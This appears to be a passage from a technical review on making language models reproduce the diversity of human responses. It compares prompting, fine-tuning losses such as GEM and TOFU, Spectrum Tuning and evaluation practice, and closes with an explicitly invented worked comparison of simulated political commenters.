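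Raising the temperature can help more when a model is too narrow but still ranks the answers correctly. In the earlier example of preference training with a weak penalty, the model gave A 92.3%, B 7.5% and C 0.2%. A temperature of 5 would change that to 52%, 32% and 16%, close to people's 50%, 30% and 20%. But a real model's vocabulary also contains thousands of unsuitable tokens, and a high temperature makes those more likely too. In the 2018 study, sentences were already ungrammatical at a temperature of 2.

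### A base model writes and an assistant chooses or edits

Prompted base models tend to give varied responses but sometimes go off topic, while instruction-tuned models stay on topic but repeat themselves. Kang and colleagues combine the two in what they call a tandem model. The base model generates several candidates for a person's next message, and an instruction-tuned model picks the one that best fits the conversation. The instruction-tuned model can't edit the candidates, so the wording always comes from the base model.

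On Reddit and the two collections of chatbot conversations, tandem models had almost the same MAUVE scores as base models. On Reddit, their diversity was also close to base models' diversity. Tandem models were better than either kind of model alone at reproducing the order of moves in a conversation, such as making a request and then giving information. For sequences of three moves in MultiWOZ, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from real conversations was 0.28 for the tandem model, and between 0.32 and 0.39 for the larger base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

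How the assistant chooses affects diversity. Suppose it chooses from eight answers generated by the scattered model. If it rejects the answers nobody gives and picks at random from the rest, A, B and C each come up a third of the time. If it picks A whenever A is available, 83% of the answers will be A, and the combined model has nearly collapsed.

An assistant given the proportions in which people choose each answer could reproduce them exactly by accepting or rejecting one answer at a time. It would always accept A, accept B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and reject everything else. This would take an average of 2.5 attempts per accepted answer. Kang and colleagues are exploring a similar idea for simulating what people know. The assistant would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows a fact, then use that probability to decide whether to accept an answer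 that relies on the fact.

Editing is another way to combine the models. In *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), a base model wrote training examples from a prompt with three samples. An instruction-tuned model then edited each example separately, correcting errors and making it more realistic while keeping its basic idea.

For grade-school math problems, the average cosine similarity between two problems was 0.31 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for the instruction-tuned version. Editing barely changed the similarity of the base model's problems. To test whether the problems were useful, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 of them and measured its accuracy on GSM8K:

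| Who wrote the problems | Who edited them | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | No one | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | No one | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | Instruction-tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | Instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 32.8% instead of 29.8%.) Adding an editor raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points, more than the 4 to 5 points gained by replacing the instruction-tuned writer with a base model.

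The base model was more varied on some tasks, but less varied than the instruction-tuned model when writing questions about the output of computer programs. It repeated phrases from the three examples, and its questions were more alike (a similarity score of 0.47, against 0.39 for the instruction-tuned model). Editing didn't fix this.

BARE is designed to produce useful training data, not to match how people write. An assistant asked to improve a rude comment may well make it polite, so choosing among drafts is safer than editing them when the goal is to imitate the commenters.

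### Several answers in one prompt

A model that gives the same answer in a hundred separate conversations may still list many different answers within one conversation, because it can see what it has already written. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) tested this in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* by having GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write software requirements for four classification tasks, either one or twenty per prompt.

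Writing twenty requirements per prompt reduced the average similarity in meaning between two requirements by 22% to 28%. The researchers also trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real requirements. Training on the sets written twenty at a time raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 6 to 44 points. Also having a model revise the prompt to maximize diversity of meaning increased variety of wording on every task but had mixed effects on the classifier.

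Zhu and colleagues compared several ways to get varied output from GPT-4o. The table shows the average similarity between two texts, so lower is more varied:

| Method | Emails | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one text per prompt | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, different random examples in each prompt | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, several texts per prompt | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Base Llama 3.1 70B | 0.35 | 0.31 |

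Asking for several texts at once brought GPT-4o close to the base model. Changing the examples helped only a little with emails and not at all with math problems, so this alone may not overcome an assistant model's usual patterns.

Picking at random from a model's list of answers may not match the proportions in which people give them. If half of people answer A, but the model lists A, B and C once each, A is picked only a third of the time. Verbalized sampling tries to correct this by also asking the model for the probability of each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one according to those probabilities.

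This method takes the random draw away from the model, which may be bad at it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model that should have produced a spread of digits answered 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

Asking for probabilities doesn't seem to help a model find more answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions, allowing up to 100 answers. With Llama 8B, the plain request covered 92% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 89%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 93% and 78%. But coverage doesn't measure how often people give each answer, so we can't tell from this test whether the stated probabilities improve distribution match.

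### Spectrum Tuning

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make better use of its prompt. Sorensen and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning often weakens in-context steerability, designed a training method to strengthen it. Spectrum Tuning works as follows:

1. Choose a source of outputs, such as one person's survey answers or a set of poems in a particular form.
2. Write a description of the source, followed by many of its outputs in random order. If each output answers a different question, put the question before it. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
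3. Compute the loss on the outputs only. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because nothing in the text indicates what it should be.
4. Update the model's weights, and go through the training data only once to limit memorization.

For the first output, the model has only the description, so it gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit it. For later outputs, it can lower the loss by learning from the earlier ones. Training on one sequence therefore rewards the model both for starting with a broad distribution and for using examples well.

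Sorensen and colleagues trained the base versions of the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on about 39,000 sequences, then tested them on tasks from other data sources. With only a description in the prompt, the trained Gemma model produced an average of 40.5 distinct valid outputs in 100 samples, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The trained Qwen model produced 32.2, compared with 10.1 for the better of its base and instruction-tuned versions, and the trained Llama model produced 37.4, compared with 24.0.

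Spectrum Tuning's gain over base models was much smaller when the prompt contained examples. With three examples and no description, the average yield was 42.1 for Spectrum Tuning and 37.2 for the base models. With both the examples and a description, the average was 49.2 for Spectrum Tuning and 44.2 for the base models. The method mainly helps by making a description alone work almost as well as examples did before tuning.

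Spectrum Tuning also matched the real proportions more closely. Its average Jensen-Shannon divergence from them was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. In 21 comparisons with base models, Spectrum Tuning was better in 10, about equal in 10 and worse in 1. Models trained with it put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for base models.

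The researchers repeated the yield test at eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10, and Spectrum Tuning still gave a better trade-off between diversity and validity. It also had the highest yield when each model used its best temperature, so a different temperature doesn't explain these gains.

They also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Yield, description only | Yield, three examples | Divergence from real proportions |
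|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 36.7 | 42.1 | 0.069 |
| Loss on the first output only | 37.9 | 33.0 | 0.067 |
| Loss on the last output only | 17.1 | 35.4 | 0.103 |
| Starts from the instruction-tuned model | 33.4 | 42.0 | 0.069 |

Training on the first output alone, which is similar to ordinary instruction tuning, was enough to produce variety from a description but made the models worse at using examples. The last row suggests that instruction tuning doesn't permanently destroy a model's variety, since a fairly small amount of further training restored most of it.

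The method is weaker when requests are precise. On one set of 100 open-ended requests, the Gemma model had a significantly higher yield, as rated by human judges, than both the base and instruction-tuned versions. On another set, it did about as well as the base model. Many of those requests had specific requirements, such as an answer in five words, which the model often failed to meet. On general tests of ability, spectrum-tuned models did about as well as base models and usually worse than instruction-tuned ones.

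### Changing the fine-tuning loss

Some researchers keep ordinary training data and change the loss. In each step, the usual loss, cross-entropy, raises the raw score of the token that appears in the training text and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative, GEM, which lowers the scores of the most probable other tokens more than cross-entropy does, and those of rare tokens less. A setting called β controls how much the two losses differ. At 1, GEM is the same as cross-entropy, and at 0 it lowers only the score of the most probable token.

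The table shows one step for four tokens when the third is correct, leaving out the learning rate, which scales every change equally:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (correct) | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score change, cross-entropy | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Score change, GEM with β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
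| Score change, GEM with β = 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with β = 0.7. The entropy of its output was 0.76, compared with 0.42 after ordinary fine-tuning. Single responses were about equally good with either loss. The extra variety helped when the model could try many times. It solved 82.5% of HumanEval programming problems within 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

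But GEM's ideal result is the target distribution with each probability raised to the power β and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.7, a perfect fit to the invented survey gives A 45%, B 31% and C 24%, or 2.81 effective answers compared with 2.63 for people. Sampling that model at a temperature of 0.7 would restore people's proportions exactly.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy with probabilities computed at a different temperature. With unlimited training, GEM would therefore have the same effect as raising the temperature of an ordinary fine-tuned model. They argue that the two models differ in practice because real training stops well short of this limit. Comparing both models across a range of temperatures would show how much of GEM's advantage remains after accounting for temperature.

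Their own loss, TOFU, adds a weight to GEM so that tokens the model predicts badly count more. The weight depends on p, the probability of the correct token, and a setting γ:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ − 1) × log p

With γ = 2, for example, the weight is 1.22 at p = 0.1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.9. The model therefore learns more from rare patterns and has little reason to become even more certain about common ones. The results for Mistral 12B on short stories are typical:

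| Fine-tuning loss | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Quality out of 5, rated by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR, another loss meant to increase diversity | 3.7 | 2.5 |

TOFU kept most of the base model's variety and most of the improvement in quality. λ-PR produced the most varied stories, but they were worse than the base model's.

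On math problems, TOFU's extra variety sometimes came with more mistakes. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained with TOFU found a correct answer in at least one attempt 88.0% of the time, compared with 81.7% when trained with cross-entropy, but the average share of correct attempts fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. The extra variety therefore helps someone who can check the answers, but someone who uses the first one is more likely to get a wrong answer than with cross-entropy.

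*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages variety only where several tokens could reasonably come next. It adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, but only at positions where the model's top few candidates have a relatively low combined probability. This usually exempts fixed phrases and necessary symbols. At p = 0.9, the penalty cancels 72% of the loss's upward push on p, so p still rises, but more slowly.

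With Llama 3.2 3B, SED-SFT lowered self-BLEU on competition math problems from 43.1 to 35.6. Average accuracy on eight math benchmarks was slightly lower than with cross-entropy before reinforcement learning (22.0% against 22.3%) but higher afterward (37.7% against 35.7%). Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, because a model that always tries the same solution has nothing better to learn from. Variety alone isn't enough, though, since GEM also made this model more varied than cross-entropy did but reached only 32.7% after the same reinforcement learning. SED-SFT's advantage also depends on its settings, and some that Chen and colleagues tried did worse than cross-entropy.

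Other recent methods try to let users control diversity directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model with special tokens for different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also lets the user request different kinds of correct answers, and reports that this preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on math and code.

Skobelev and colleagues found that ordinary cross-entropy was enough when they had plenty of data from the target population, so fine-tuning may not need a special loss. Cross-entropy is the better choice in that situation, because a loss that favors variety could make a well-fitted model's responses more varied than the target population's.

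Special losses such as GEM and TOFU are more useful when the training data doesn't cover the full range of good answers, a gap that more of the same data can't fill. They can preserve alternatives that the base model could already produce, but they don't indicate how common those alternatives are among people.

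## How to weigh the two scores when comparing methods

An evaluator has to decide what the output is for before comparing scores, because extra variety that one use requires can be an error in another.

### Four purposes

When a question has one right answer, reference match is the score that matters. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of naming the largest Spanish-speaking country. If several samples contain two different answers, at least one is wrong. Models gave an average of two different answers to questions of this kind when the researchers raised the temperature, or asked for varied responses without specifying what should vary. Some variety can still help, such as several ways of solving a math problem, as long as they all reach the same solution.

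The choice of diversity measure also depends on the purpose. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Variety of wording correlated with the majority's judgments at 0.63, and embedding distance at 0.78. The correlation was highest, at 0.90 to 0.94, for AI judges told which kind of difference mattered for the task.

A method meant to imitate a population should match the target distribution, and its diversity should be judged against the target's. When the match is poor, the collision ratio from Skobelev and colleagues shows whether the responses vary too little or too much.

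The variety should also come from differences between people rather than randomness in each person's answers. If half of a group always answers "yes" and the other half always answers "no", a model that flips a coin for each simulated person will match the totals, but its simulated people will contradict themselves half the time when asked again. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the demographic and political details of real survey respondents, and the simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Raising the temperature or adding life stories weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly.

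With Qwen3.8-27B, these remedies left simulated people only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same survey twice, ten days apart. Their correlations differed from people's by 1.46 to 1.87 on the study's error scale, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. When the researchers made the simulated people about as consistent as real ones, the error rose to between 2.24 and 2.54, which means much of the apparent improvement had come from noise.

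For brainstorming and synthetic training data, the best score is usually yield, the number of distinct valid outputs. Sorensen and colleagues treat this as a separate goal from distribution match, because it doesn't matter how often each valid output comes up. But the evaluator has to define "distinct" so that, for example, a story with new names and the same plot doesn't count as a new idea.

A model meant to imitate one person should be judged on how close its answers are to that person's, relative to how much the person's own answers vary. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, respondents who answered the same questions twice matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.7%, so a model that scored 100% against one set of answers would be more consistent than the person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that models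 imitating these respondents reached 71.7%, or 88% of the respondents' own consistency.

An accuracy score also needs a lower reference point. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarizes 19 studies that used models of the same respondents. Accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.748 when the model had a person's full survey history, 0.746 with only demographic details, 0.734 with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. A score of 0.748 is therefore very weak evidence that the model captured the individual. The simulated answers also varied less from person to person than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

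### Why raw diversity should not be averaged with target alignment

Suppose an evaluator scores two methods from 0 to 1. The prompted model gets 0.80 for diversity and 0.50 for target alignment, and the fine-tuned model gets 0.40 and 0.75. A weighted average can make either one the winner:

| Weight on diversity | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
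| 50% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The winner changes at a weight of about 38%. Equal weights make the prompted model win, so they are not a neutral choice here.

Higher raw diversity can be better or worse, a more basic problem that better weights wouldn't solve. If people's diversity is 0.45 on this scale, the fine-tuned model is slightly too uniform and the prompted model is far too varied, yet the excess diversity still raises the prompted model's average. Mixing random text into the prompted model's output might raise its diversity to 0.95 and lower its alignment to 0.40. Its equal-weight average would then rise from 0.65 to 0.675, although the output would be worse for almost any purpose.

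If the alignment score already measures how closely a model's responses match the target distribution, adding a diversity score counts variety twice, because a model can't match that distribution without the right amount of variety.

The case for a single number is that someone eventually has to choose a method, which is hard when two scores rank the methods differently. A single number is even more important in an automated search, which has to rank thousands of candidates without a person's help. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a search for programs that write instructions for simulated customers. It scores each program by a weighted sum of how human the conversations look and how well a group of simulated customers covers the range of real ones. The weight on coverage increases as the group grows from 5 to 10 simulated customers.

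That sum is easier to defend than the average above because its coverage score compares the simulated customers with real ones, so behavior far outside the human range lowers that score. The search also keeps the best candidate for each combination of the two scores, not only the best one overall.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, make the weight meaningful by tying it to how people read. They assume that a user who sees an answer will ask for another with probability p, which they call patience. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. For k answers, the score is

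utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

Suppose one model gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 9, and another gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 6. At p = 0, the user reads only one answer, and the repetitive model scores higher, 9 to 6. At p = 0.8, it scores lower, 2.0 to 6. The scores are equal when p is about one third.

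The ranking of real models changed in the same way. Among the openly available Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, larger ones did better when only one answer counted, but their advantage shrank or reversed as patience (p) rose. At p = 0.8, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had a utility of 4.63, compared with 3.77 for the 27-billion-parameter version. High diversity didn't guarantee high utility. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of any model, 6.7 out of 10, but its utility was only 2.81, compared with 3.39 for the largest Llama model, which gave 3.2 distinct answers.

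Basing the weights on readers' patience works well when people read answers one at a time and stop when they are satisfied, but not for a simulated electorate, where a repeated answer may be right.

An evaluator who has to choose a method can publish both scores, with the curve that each method traces as its temperature changes, and then state her weights and the reason for them. She should choose the weights before she sees the results, since otherwise she can pick ones that favor her preferred method. Readers with another purpose can then apply different weights, which they couldn't do if she published only an average of 0.65, because they can't recover the two scores from it. The product of fidelity and diversity from Wang and colleagues does measure overall match, but it is similar for two models with opposite faults in the invented survey, at 0.45 for the collapsed model and 0.52 for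 the scattered one.

The trade-off between the two scores may depend on how one measures them. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off for GPT-4o when they compared variety of wording with a general quality score, but it nearly disappeared when they used measures designed for each task. Part of that result may be circular, because their prompts asked for the same kinds of difference that their AI judges then counted. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether a loss of quality persists under a measure that suits the task.

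### Movement and movement toward the target

Examples and training both change a model's output, and a large change can look like successful adaptation. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separate how far a prompt moves a model's answers from whether it moves them toward people's. If d is a distance between 0 and 1, the two quantities are

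shift = d(before, after)

gain = d(before, target) − d(after, target)

They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of country and language. The starting point was each model's answer to the plain question in English. One prompt only changed the language. The others also stated that the user came from a particular country, asked the model to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The last column below is the gain divided by the shift:

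| Model and prompt | Shift | Gain | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, user's country | 0.166 | 0.007 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, answer as a person from there | 0.193 | 0.031 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, predict a person's answer | 0.261 | 0.073 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user's country | 0.150 | 0.018 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict a person's answer | 0.209 | 0.019 | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B, language only | 0.128 | −0.034 | −27% |

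The gain can't exceed the shift, because answers can't get closer to people's by more than the distance they moved. For GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction moved the answers further than stating the user's country did, and much more of that movement brought them closer to people's. For Claude, the prediction prompt also moved answers further, but brought them almost no closer to people's. Translating the question moved Qwen's answers away from people's.

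You can use the same calculation to compare in-context learning with fine-tuning, taking the starting model without examples as "before". If ten examples make the output much more varied, the shift is large, but only the gain shows whether the examples helped.

The study's scores are limited in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest gain, 0.075, but gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. The 21,008 responses also include only one for each combination of model, prompt, question and country, so the gain is higher for typical answers and can't measure response diversity.

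### Same model, same examples, equal tuning

The call for fair comparisons of the two methods goes back to 2023. Several studies had concluded that prompted models do better than fine-tuned ones on test questions unlike their examples, but most had compared a large prompted model, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), with a much smaller fine-tuned one, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million).

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on seven sizes of one model family, OPT, with 16 examples for each method. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On unusual test questions for this task, the largest prompted model beat the smallest fine-tuned one by 11 percentage points. When both models had 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning won by 12 points, and at 30 billion the methods were within 2 points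 of each other. Using the same starting model for both methods, at the same stage of its training, avoids mistaking a difference between models for a difference between methods.

Mosbach and colleagues also drew ten sets of examples. On a similar task, the largest prompted model did well on the unusual questions with only four of them. An evaluator who tried a single set could have concluded either that the model handles such questions well or that it doesn't.

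Giving each method the same number of examples keeps the evaluator from crediting a method for gains that came from more data. But testing at one number isn't enough, because the methods improve at different rates. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of in-context learning rose from 42.4% with one example to 89.3% with 16, but only to 89.6% with 32, while fine-tuning was still improving at 32. A test that stopped at 16 examples would have favored in-context learning, so the evaluator should test with several numbers of examples and report the results for each.

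Prompt size used to limit the number of examples. For one of the tasks in the 2023 study, 32 examples were too many for OPT. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) put 400 examples, about 14,000 tokens, into the prompt of a model with only 1 billion parameters. It took the examples from the fine-tuning data and tested both methods on the same questions.

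Testing the two methods together is also worthwhile. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning often beat in-context learning with as few as 10 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning a model to use examples in its prompt consistently matched or beat the better of the two methods.

A comparison can be unfair even with equal data if one method runs with poor settings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that in some studies where in-context learning did better, models were fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data. They compared each method at its best settings, on artificial languages that no model could have seen. Fine-tuning was better at recognizing new strings from the language in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on other languages.

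Ghosh and colleagues also argue that one can't compare the two methods by their loss, because both the prompt and the weights differ. They instead test whether a model gives grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. This tests grammar well but not distribution match, because a model could pass and still get the proportions of the grammatical strings badly wrong. Loss on people's answers is still informative when both methods start from the same model, because it measures how much probability each method gives to what people wrote.

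Each method should be tuned well, and with the same number of settings. If ten settings are equally good but their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points higher on average than a single setting. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found unequal tuning in the evidence for min-p, a sampling method whose inventors reported gains in both quality and diversity. In one set of tests, the inventors tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling, and about ten times as many as for ordinary sampling. With equal numbers of settings, min-p had no consistent advantage on GSM8K math problems.

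Testing each method over the same range of temperatures is more informative than comparing them at a single temperature, where one method may be near its best and the other far from it. The sweep also shows whether a method's advantage occurs at temperatures people would choose. In a second round of human ratings, for example, min-p beat the other methods mainly at high temperatures, where all the methods scored worse than they did at lower ones.

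### Samples, references and baselines

Measuring response diversity takes several samples per prompt. Five samples give only 10 pairs to compare, while 20 give 190. The evaluator also needs several human replies per prompt as references, to see how much people's replies differ.

Evaluators should check which outputs are valid before measuring diversity, since otherwise they will count mistakes as diversity. They should also report the share of invalid outputs, because a method can fail half of the time and still produce varied valid outputs.

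An evaluation should hold out both people and questions. Testing on new people helps detect a model that repeats stock phrases, and testing on new questions helps detect one that has only learned the usual answers.

Comparing one group of people with another shows how good a score can realistically get. The human groups in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* usually scored below 1 on coverage because a small group can't represent every kind of customer. Comparing a model's score with the human score is fair only if the human and model samples are the same size.

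A simple statistical model is another useful baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models as survey respondents, and the best one had an overall score of 0.81. A statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. According to the paper, language models are adequate for a pilot study of which direction an effect goes, but not for replacing a human sample.

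Uncertainty intervals keep the evaluator from mistaking luck for a difference between methods. Replies to the same post are not independent, so she should calculate the intervals by resampling whole posts or people. Some questions are harder for every method, so she should also compare the methods on the same resampled sets, as Bang and colleagues did with 200 random half-samples.

Making many comparisons also produces some apparent successes by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the first human ratings of min-p and found it significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

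### An invented comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to simulate how commenters respond to politicians' posts. Because she is imitating a population, she chooses distribution match as the main score before she begins. She uses the same base model for both methods and gives each the same 200 example replies. She repeats the experiment with five sets of examples and averages the results.

For each test post, she has 100 real replies from people who wrote none of the examples. Half serve as the target and half as the human baseline. She draws 50 replies per post from each method. Assistants who don't know where a reply came from mark whether it makes sense as a response to the post, then sort the valid replies by main point.

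She first uses 20 posts to choose the temperatures:

| Method and temperature | Valid replies | Collision ratio, all replies | Collision ratio, valid replies | Total variation from people | Distinct valid points in 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 0.7 | 92% | 1.18 | 1.40 | 0.31 | 7.9 |
| Prompted, 1.0 | 80% | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 10.4 |
| Prompted, 1.3 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
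| Fine-tuned, 0.7 | 98% | 1.58 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 1.0 | 95% | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuned, 1.3 | 84% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9.1 |

At a temperature of 1, the prompted model seems more varied than people when all replies are counted (0.70), but it is slightly less varied when only valid replies are counted (1.10). The apparent extra variety came entirely from replies that made no sense, because no two of those were alike.

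A collision ratio of exactly 1 doesn't by itself make a setting the best choice. The fine-tuned model reaches that ratio at a temperature of 1.3, but its replies match people's better at 1.0. She therefore chooses temperatures of 1.0 for fine-tuning and 0.7 for prompting, and tests both on 60 new posts by other politicians.

On these posts, the total variation distance from the real replies is 0.26 for the fine-tuned model and 0.32 for the prompted one, a difference of 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.10). The two halves of the real replies differ from each other by 0.19, so the fine-tuned model's error beyond this human baseline is 0.07, about half of the prompted model's 0.13.

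Without examples or fine-tuning, the model's output was 0.52 away from people's. Prompting shifted the output by 0.48 and brought it 0.20 closer to people's. Fine-tuning shifted it by 0.47 and brought it 0.26 closer. The two methods changed the output by almost the same amount, but more of the change from fine-tuning was toward people's output.

The result depends on the number of examples. When she repeats the test with only five, the prompted model is closer to people than the fine-tuned model is, with a distance of 0.39 against 0.45. With 200 examples, she should choose fine-tuning for the simulation.

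A politician's speechwriter who wants to anticipate as many objections as possible would instead use the last column of the table, with a different temperature for each method. On the 60 new posts, the prompted model at temperature 1.0 averages 10.2 distinct valid points and the fine-tuned model at 1.3 averages 9.3. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 2.0, so the test doesn't establish which method is better for this purpose. Testing four times as many posts would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the speechwriter can't wait for a larger test, prompting is the reasonable choice because it needs no training run.
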